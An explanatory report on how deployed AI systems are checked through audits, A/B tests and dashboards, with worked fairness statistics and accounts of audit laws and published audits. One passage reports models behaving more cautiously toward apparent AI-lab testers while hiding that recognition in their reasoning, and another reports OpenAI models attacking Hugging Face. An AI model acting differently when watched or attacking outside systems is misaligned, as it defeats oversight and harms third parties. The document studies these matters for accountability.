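# Algorithm audits, A/B tests and dashboards for monitoring AI systems in use

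## What the three tools are and what they measure

AI systems now inform decisions about loans, jobs and medical care, and help select what people read. The organisation that runs such a system, its operator, normally tests it before release on a fixed set of cases with known answers, which is called offline evaluation. Once the outputs affect real people or decisions, the system is called a production system, and operators and outsiders check it mainly with three other tools. An audit is a systematic check of the system against a stated claim, standard or expectation. An A/B test is an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of the system and compares the results. A dashboard is a screen of regularly updated charts and alarms computed from the running system's logs.

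### Why a tested system needs checking again

A bank, for example, screens loan applications with a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default, and it refuses everyone above a cut-off. Before release, the bank tested the model on past loans that it had kept out of the training data, and the model did well.

That result holds for the applications, software and customers of that time. If interest rates rise or the bank starts to advertise to students, new applications may stop resembling the old ones. If a supplier of credit data switches from yearly to monthly income, one of the model's inputs will be wrong by a factor of twelve, even though nobody has changed the model. People also respond to the model. Applicants learn which answers get a loan, and loan officers stop reading each file. The model can also affect the outcome it predicts, since a customer with a bad score may get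 a higher interest rate and default because of it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this sort of feedback, in which a deployed model changes people's later actions and outcomes.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes "silent failures", in which a system's accuracy or fairness gets worse without an error message, while the system stays available and returns technically valid answers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds two less technical reasons for distrust: competition rewards companies for releasing early, and a company can engineer its product to pass a known test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

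There is wide agreement that somebody should keep checking AI systems in use, but not on how to do it. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring deployed AI and reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

### Three tools for one loan model

| Tool | A question about the loan model | Who runs it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Does the bank refuse women more often than men with similar finances? | The bank's staff, a firm it pays, a regulator, researchers or journalists | Before release, on a schedule, or after a complaint |
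| A/B test | Does the new version lose less money per application than the old one? | The bank | When it is considering a change |
| Dashboard | Do this week's applications and approvals look like last month's? | The bank's engineers and risk staff | All the time |

The audit is the most loosely defined of the three tools. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a definition from the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, which requires only a rigorous and systematic evaluation against claims, expectations or standards. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book, gave a narrower description to Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*. In that description, auditors probe a system and measure its outputs, without direct access to its internals, to infer how it works and how it affects people. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, include independence in the definition,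 which would rule out a check by the team that built the loan model.

In an A/B test, the bank would randomly assign each incoming application to the old or the new version. Random assignment makes the two groups of applicants alike on average, even in ways the bank has not recorded, so a difference in results beyond what chance would produce comes from the version. Outsiders can rarely run such a test because they don't control which version a customer gets. The test also only compares the versions with each other, so the new one may reduce losses while both treat some group of applicants badly.

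In the process Naveed and colleagues describe, a dashboard's operator first defines expected behaviour, a baseline and an acceptable range. The operator then collects inputs, outputs, logs and, where they exist, real outcomes, and compares them with the baseline using fixed rules or statistical tests. An alarm may lead staff to repair the data, return to an earlier version or retrain the model. If approvals of women fall by a third in March, a good dashboard will show the drop, but a person usually has to find out why, and that investigation may well become an audit.

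### Where the methods came from

The word "audit", as applied to algorithms, comes at least as much from the study of discrimination as from accounting. In a paired-tester study, two people who match in income, age and manner but differ in race ask about the same flat or apply for the same job, and the researcher records who gets the viewing or the interview. Social scientists and fair-housing groups used this method for decades before researchers applied it to websites in the 2010s, replacing the testers with made-up accounts or chosen inputs. Christian Sandvig and colleagues set out the possible designs in 2014. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, which did much to bring algorithm audits to public attention.

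A/B tests come from the randomised field trials of twentieth-century agriculture and medicine. Web companies adopted them around 2000, when it became easy to show two versions of a page to thousands of visitors. Dashboards come from software operations, where engineers had long monitored response times, error rates and server load, and later added charts of AI models' behaviour.

### Accuracy, the two kinds of error, and calibration

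Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. The model flags 300 as likely defaulters, of whom 150 would default and 150 would repay. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. The model is right about the 150 defaulters it flags and the 650 repayers it doesn't, so its accuracy is 80%. A bank that lent to everybody without a model would also be right 80% of the time.

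So it helps to separate the errors. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the predicted outcome whom the model flags anyway: 150 of the 800 good payers, about 19%. The false negative rate is the share of people *with* the outcome whom the model misses: 50 of the 200 defaulters, or 25%. For the bank that lends to everybody the two rates are 0% and 100%. A false positive costs an applicant a loan and a false negative costs the bank money, so the two parties may reasonably want different cut-offs. (Some lenders count approval as the "positive" result. That swaps the two names, and a reader of an audit has to check which convention it follows.)

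Calibration concerns the scores behind the decisions. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of applicants with a predicted 10% chance of default actually default, about 20% of those with a predicted 20% chance do, and so on.

An auditor can compute any of these for one subgroup at a time, such as women, or applicants under 25, and a gap between subgroups may indicate unfairness. People disagree about which gaps count. ProPublica argued that COMPAS disadvantaged Black defendants because their false positive rate was higher. The developer replied that the tool satisfied a different standard, calibration across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues take this case to show that auditors can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has specified the criterion. More data would not have settled the dispute, because an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both standards when the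 groups reoffend at different rates.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a simpler measure that does not account for errors. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable result, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| | Applied | Selected | Refused | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
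| Men | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.40 |

The impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. This is an important threshold in US employment practice because of guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, adopted with other agencies in 1978. Under those guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but not a rate above four-fifths. This rule doesn't cover a ratio of exactly 0.8.

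The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting made the pool of applicants unusual. Adverse impact alone does not make a selection procedure unlawful, because the employer can defend the procedure by validating it, for example by showing that it predicts job performance. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the same law may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

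The rule's federal legal basis is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (harm to a group from a neutral-looking practice, whatever the employer intended) are unconstitutional. The EEOC plans to rescind the part that interprets the law. The National Law Review reported that final action was planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared by early December. By contrast, four states (California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois) recently wrote disparate-impact liability into statute, and some of them also adopted the federal guidelines, according to Allen and Timko in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*.

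The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on employment, so for lending it has only ever been an informal benchmark. Credit is covered by a separate statute, under which the federal consumer-finance regulator has stopped using disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported the change in April, and it took effect on 21 July. The impact ratio is still useful for describing what a model does, regardless of how a court would treat it.

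### How much of the gap could be luck

The ratio would be 0.82 if the bank in the table had selected one more woman, and 0.78 if it had selected one fewer. When a single decision can move a measure across a threshold, the measure should be reported with its uncertainty.

Sampling error is the difference between a figure computed from a limited number of cases and the figure the same process would give in the long run. It matters even when the auditor has every application the bank received, because the auditor usually wants to know how the model treats men and women in general, and last month's 200 applicants are a sample of those who might have applied. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the computed figure. Auditors mostly use 95% intervals, calculated by a method whose range would contain the long-run figure in about 95 of 100 repetitions.

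For the difference between the two selection rates, 0.10, the calculation is short. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = √0.0049 = 0.07,

and the 95% interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.07, or from about −0.04 to 0.24. Zero lies inside it. The same method applied to the logarithm of the impact ratio gives a range from 0.59 to 1.09. So the table is compatible with a model that selects women at three-fifths of the men's rate, and also with one that slightly favours them.

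With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same rates, the interval for the ratio shrinks to between 0.73 and 0.88. Now there is clearly a gap, but it remains open whether it lies above or below four-fifths. Even 10,000 of each leave a range from 0.78 to 0.83. An auditor who reports "passes" or "fails" without the interval is throwing away most of what the data can tell. (The same arithmetic decides how many users an A/B test needs.)

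### Ground truth, and what replaces it

Calculating selection rates requires only a record of decisions and each applicant's group. Measuring accuracy, error rates and calibration also requires ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which to judge a prediction. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that in lending, repayment outcomes can take years to appear, and that the bank may see them only for the applicants it approved.

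The missing outcomes leave a wide range of possible error rates. Suppose 81 of the 90 people approved in the table repay, 45 of the 50 men and 36 of the 40 women. The bank might report that 90% of its approvals are correct, for men and women alike. But nobody knows what the 110 refused applicants would have done. If all of them would have defaulted, the model was right about 191 of the 200 people and its false positive rate is zero. If all of them would have repaid, it was right about only 81, and it refused 110 of the 191 good payers, a false positive rate of 58%. Both extremes are implausible, but the bank can't rule out either from its records alone.

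Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The problem also arises in bail decisions, where a court cannot observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have reoffended. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies of credit models in which tests on approved applicants systematically misstated the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

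Collecting more records of the same kind would not help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are visible for a quarter of the population, and half of those outcomes are zeros and half are ones. One predictor always predicts zero and another always predicts one, so each is wrong on half the visible cases. The first is much better if every hidden outcome is zero, and the second is much better if every hidden outcome is one. The visible data would be the same in both cases, however much was collected.

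An assumption or new information does help. An analyst can fill in the missing outcomes with a second model's guesses, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines, but the audit then depends on the quality of those guesses. Mansouri instead has the analyst state how far the hidden cases may differ from visible ones with the same characteristics. Suppose half of the approved applicants with some profile repay, and the odds of repayment among the refused may differ by at most a factor of two. Then between one third and two thirds of the refused would repay, and the analyst reports the corresponding range of risk. It also matters which missing outcomes are recovered. In experiments that masked known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen where they were most informative, removed a median 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% when they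 were chosen at random.

That only works where the outcome exists somewhere, as when a patient went to another hospital. When a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment to look up. To find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, the bank would have to lend to a few of them, chosen at random, and accept some losses. Alternatively, it can use a measure available for every applicant, such as profit per application. This is why the A/B test in the table of tools compares losses per application and not default rates among borrowers.

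Most operators use a proxy measure instead of waiting for the outcome they want to know about. A proxy is something easy to record that stands in for that outcome. The bank might count missed payments in the first three months, or how often loan officers overrule the model. The operator of a chatbot counts thumbs-up clicks, since it seldom learns whether an answer was useful. Proxies are quick and inexpensive to collect, but they can stop tracking the outcome. For example, loan officers who have stopped reading the files will overrule the model less often, and the chart will show an improvement even if the model is no better.

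### Drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs (X), its predictions (Ŷ), or the relation between its inputs and the true outcomes (Y). An operator needs different data to detect each kind.

- **Input drift** is a change in the distribution of X. The bank's advertising brings in students, and the average applicant is suddenly 23 with no credit history.
- **Prediction drift** is a change in the distribution of Ŷ. The model used to flag 30% of applicants and now flags 45%.
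- **Concept drift** is a change in the distribution of Y given X. Applicants look the same on paper, but a local factory has closed and people with that profile now default twice as often.

The bank can chart input and prediction drift the same day, using only its logs. Neither is necessarily a fault. If applicants really have become riskier, the model should flag more of them. Concept drift does make the model wrong, but it can leave inputs and predictions unchanged, so the bank needs ground truth to see it directly, with the delays and gaps just described. A dashboard therefore shows soonest the changes that are least certain to matter. Operators decide how to measure drift and when to raise an alarm based on statistics and on how many false alarms the staff will tolerate.

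### Who audits, what, how and when

Diakopoulos sorts audits by these four questions, and the answers go a long way towards deciding how much weight a result can bear.

Auditors differ mainly in their independence from the operator. In an internal audit, the operator's own staff do the work. In a commissioned audit, the operator pays a firm or researchers to do it, and in an external audit, the auditors are neither employees nor contractors of the operator. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Diakopoulos puts more stress on the power and independence of the unit inside the company, and would call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance". But the least independent auditors tend to have the most access to the system. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, internal teams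 have white-box access, meaning they can see the model's internals and training process. Third-party auditors have partial access, and outside researchers and ordinary users have black-box access, meaning they can only feed in inputs and look at outputs.

An auditor could examine the bank's model, the whole application process around it, or how the bank governs both. The auditor may judge these against a law, an industry norm or the bank's own advertising. Some harms are hard to audit because they have no obvious measure or take years to appear.

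Audit methods include comparing a system's inputs with its outputs, reading its code and interviewing staff. Auditors of online platforms also simulate users or ask real users to donate records of what they saw. Diakopoulos considers donated records better evidence of what people actually experience, and notes that good methods make findings harder for the audited company to dispute.

An audit before release can prevent harm, but the auditors have to guess how people will use the system. An audit after release examines real behaviour, but Verma and colleagues warn that harm may spread while the auditors work and the operator prepares a remedy. Audits can follow a particular event, recur on a schedule or run continuously. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for continuous audits, in which somebody checks statistically that the system stays within fairness and safety limits for as long as it runs.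 A continuous audit is much like a dashboard, except that it has an explicit standard and an outsider may monitor the results.

Federal guidance partly determines when US banks check their models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It covers both validating models and monitoring them in use, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

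## Audits run or paid for by the operator

Operators audit their own systems partly to find problems before a customer, a journalist or a court does. Their staff can examine almost everything, but the operator decides what they examine and how much of the results anyone else may read.

### An internal audit step by step

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an audit procedure with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they borrowed from aerospace, medicine and finance, where auditors follow fixed steps and document their work. They illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy that has two clients, one that wants software to flag possible child abuse and another that wants a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile.

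In the scoping stage, the auditors write down what the system is for, whom it could affect and which of the company's stated principles apply. They do little work on the system itself. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The worst likely result is an annoyed or excluded customer for the photo booth, and a child's death or a family separated for no reason for the abuse tool.

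During mapping, the auditors find out who built which part and how the parts fit together, mostly by interviewing engineers and managers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team lists the foreseeable ways a product could fail and ranks them for testing. The smile detector, for example, may fail more often for autistic people, or for people from cultures where it is customary to look serious in photographs. The interviews should also bring out value judgments that can't be seen in the product team's figures, such as how many false positives the team accepted in order to avoid a false negative.

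Next, the auditors collect design papers, descriptions of the training data and "model cards", which are short standard summaries of a model's purpose and performance. Some of these documents are often missing, and the auditors can make the team write them or write them themselves. In the photo-booth example, the training pictures look fairly balanced by sex, at 58% women, but 78% of the people in them are 45 or younger, so the auditors know to test the detector on older faces.

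In the testing stage, the auditors check for the failures they ranked highest, using inputs chosen to break the system, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree on fixes with the product team and write a summary report. The company can then launch the product, change it or abandon it.

Raji and colleagues designed this audit procedure for products before launch, but an operator can repeat it for each major update of a production system. Records from the first audit may help trace a later fault to its source. Both clients in the paper are invented, so it doesn't show whether the procedure prevents harm. Companies also decide which systems to audit, and that choice may matter more than how they conduct the audits.

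### What insiders can see

The main argument for internal audits is that internal auditors have better access. In the loan example, the bank's own auditors can read the logs of real applications, the model's training data, the code that turns a score into a refusal, and last year's versions of all three. They can also ask the engineer who set the cut-off why it is there.

Operators often have little more demographic data than outside auditors do. US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race or sex except for mortgages, and most websites never ask about race. A company can therefore have a billion logged decisions and still be unable to split them by the subgroups a fairness audit needs. Twitter and OpenAI both had to work around this problem.

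### Three published internal audits

In September 2020, Twitter users posted test pictures showing that the site's automatic crop often kept a white face and cut out a Black one. The crop came from a model that predicts which part of a picture people will look at first. Twitter said it had tested the model before release and found no evidence of racial or gender bias. In 2021 three of its researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, tested the model again. They used photographs of celebrities, with race and gender labels from the public database Wikidata. They joined two pictures from different groups and recorded which one the model selected.

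Without bias, each group would be chosen half the time. Twitter reported an 8% difference from that even split in favour of women over men, and a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black people. The difference in favour of white people was 7% among women and 2% among men.

The study needed no human graders, because the model's chosen point lies in one picture or the other. Twitter also published its code, so outsiders could rerun the test. But they could not find out how often the crop had gone wrong on users' own photographs, which may not resemble the celebrity pictures in the study. Twitter largely gave up automatic cropping, and that summer it offered prizes to outsiders who found further biases in the model. The winning entry showed that the model favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company dismissed most of the team responsible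 for this work.

A chatbot is harder to audit because its answers are open-ended. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI examined whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names. They used names as a proxy for sex and race, which OpenAI had not recorded. At the time, ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers had 1.1 million English prompts from paying users, with personal details removed. They generated new answers to the first message of each chat under different names from a list of 350. They left out later messages because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else.

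A second language model graded the answers. The researchers gave it a prompt and two answers, without showing which name went with which answer, and asked whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. In an earlier version of the test that revealed the groups, the grader labelled nearly every difference harmful, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the groups.

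Chatbots vary their answers from one attempt to the next, so some stereotyped pairs arise by luck. Suppose a user asks for project ideas, and the chatbot suggests education half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the name. In 25% of random pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another 25% it will be the other way round. The study therefore used a difference:

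net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs.

Here the net rate is zero. If the woman got education 60% of the time and the man 40%, the two rates would be 36% and 16%, and the net rate 20%.

On random prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for all six models. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes, and on these the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Versions from before the final stage of training, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers, had biases roughly 3 to 12 times as large. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

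Human raters mostly agreed with the grader about gender but agreed less about race, so the low figures for racial stereotypes are less certain. To protect privacy, the raters worked only with public chats. Outsiders can't rerun the main study because its prompts are private. However, Eloundou and colleagues published how ChatGPT receives a name, so anyone can repeat the method on other prompts. The method doesn't detect unequal treatment based on how people write rather than on their names.

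In October 2025 OpenAI reported on political bias in ChatGPT. Its staff wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults, such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI then used the same model to score a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias.

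That last figure is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If only one answer in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers could be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the rate was low partly because slanted questions are rare. Outsiders could not check the sample or find out how much of it was political, and they had to trust one OpenAI model to detect bias in another.

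In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who they believe the user is, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Transluce changed the user's stated identity and kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously and to reason at greater length. Newer models no longer mention in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person. A company's own testers may therefore see more caution than its customers do. Replaying real prompts, as OpenAI did in 2024, should reduce this problem, provided that nothing else in the test identifies the tester.

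### Yearly audits of large platforms

No law required Twitter or OpenAI to publish these studies. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The duty applies to services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, so the auditors have a legal right to much of what an insider can see.

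The report has to name the auditor, declare the auditor's interests, describe the methods and give an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A negative conclusion about any one obligation makes the whole opinion negative, so the separate conclusions are more informative than the overall opinion. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

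These audits cover the AI systems that recommend posts and videos, and the Commission's detailed rules allow auditors to run experiments on them. But the audits test compliance with legal duties, such as explaining the main parameters of a feed or assessing the risks it creates, so a platform could receive a positive opinion even if no one measured whether its feed treats two groups of users alike.

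The law also uses words such as "timely" without giving a number. Under the Commission's rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who adopts those benchmarks is checking whether the platform met its own targets. In a 2024 review of the audit provisions, Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann warned that the routines of traditional audit firms, subcontracting and tight deadlines could crowd out the more ambitious methods that researchers had developed.

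### The dispute over independence

Article 37 bars the auditor from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and from accepting a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

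A narrow scope can undermine an audit as much as the operator's payment can. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a developer that hires a firm for a narrow review and receives a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The firm may also have helped design the controls it is reviewing. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the example is realistic.

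Defenders of internal and commissioned audits reply that a fully independent auditor who sees only outputs will miss most of what matters. Raji and colleagues treat internal and independent audits as complementary, since internal auditors produce documents that outsiders can later examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that companies building the most advanced models use both their own staff and outside specialists. A chief audit executive inside the company would direct both groups and give them different levels of access to secrets. The audits would cover the company's organisation as well as its models, on the grounds that risks increasingly depend on organisational controls.

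Auditors who don't work for the operator can still get access, either through a law such as Article 37 or through a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information, including how a company uses its models internally and how it makes safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance, with higher levels justifying more confidence in the findings. It proposes the lowest level as a baseline for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

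In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. But he expects auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks to find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

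They also disagree with Amodei about redaction. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose of an audit. That seems too strong, since an auditor may well find a flaw that criminals could use. But readers can't tell why a paragraph was blacked out, so somebody outside the company would have to check the redactions.

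An auditor can depend on the company it audits even if it receives no fee. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services, which OpenAI provided free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Few nonprofits could have paid for those services themselves, though this doesn't show that the findings were wrong.

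The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer did its own tests from those that examine the same safety claims by other methods. The first kind can catch errors and unsupported conclusions. The second is more likely to find a harm the company never tested for, so it helps to know which kind a commissioned audit was.

### Rules on who may audit

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and later that month the White House announced an agreement with AI companies. None of them legally requires an operator to have an audit.

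| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Must an operator have an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force | Yes, every year, if it runs a designated platform or search engine |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | No, it regulates the auditors |
| California SB 813 | Signed; state must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 | No, the law explicitly rules this out |
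| White House accord | Voluntary agreement, signed 29 September 2026 | The companies promised it, without legal force |

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to the legislature's digest of the final version, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering, and people can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a newspaper's test of a chatbot would probably not count. Registered auditors may not have a financial or business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

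The legislature weakened one safeguard. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. State-licensed accountants and accounting firms can be exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, since they already answer to their own board.

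SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of quality. The state will designate auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may charge the company they assess market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result. They must be free of the company's control and report each year to the state on their methods and funding. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, but the state has another year to write the criteria.

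Companies may still have a reason to hire such an auditor, because an audit that met a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system. That could reward careful companies, but could equally lead companies to look for the cheapest audit that qualifies.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's new term for AI), which covers the developers of the most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers. A company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls, and have an independent board committee receive all the reports. If the company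 pays the external auditor, the third layer is a commissioned audit.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether laws should follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep the promise with either a months-long investigation or a short review by a firm that helped to build its controls.

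## Audits of recorded decisions in hiring and health care

The White House accord leaves open what an audit has to contain, but New York City told auditors of hiring software which figures to calculate. Auditors normally calculate them from a log of the software's past decisions about real applicants. These records show what happened to people, which a test before release can't do, but they include only what the employer or vendor chose to store.

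### What New York City requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. The law covers software that helps employers screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must tell applicants about the tool in advance. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must at least test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity.

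The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out the detailed rules in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores instead, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who scored above the median. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates. The auditor does this for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women, so a full audit contains 23 ratios.

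In the department's worked example, a vendor pools the records of several employers. The tool selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.98. Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, whose ratio of 0.79 is the lowest in the example. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must give a reason and publish the group's size and rate.

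The employer must post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. No result counts as a failure, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, explains that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. An employer whose tool selects Black applicants half as often as white ones can comply with Local Law 144 by publishing that figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the figure could help someone who sues.

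The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer may therefore need an audit for software that another employer can use without one. Software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job.

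### Why few audits appeared

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the software. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices.

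The researchers found no audit for 95% of employers, but these employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such software, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the audit on an obscure page, or have paid for one and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in the city, although it used them more widely elsewhere.

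The published audits were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024) thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below this four-fifths threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, without explaining why.

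Employers have a motive to hide bad results, though none of this proves that they do. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A company's lawyers may reasonably consider the fine less dangerous than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. Because the law requires publication and sets no passing mark, employers with the worst results have the most reason not to publish.

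### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to save copies during the search. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool is in use.

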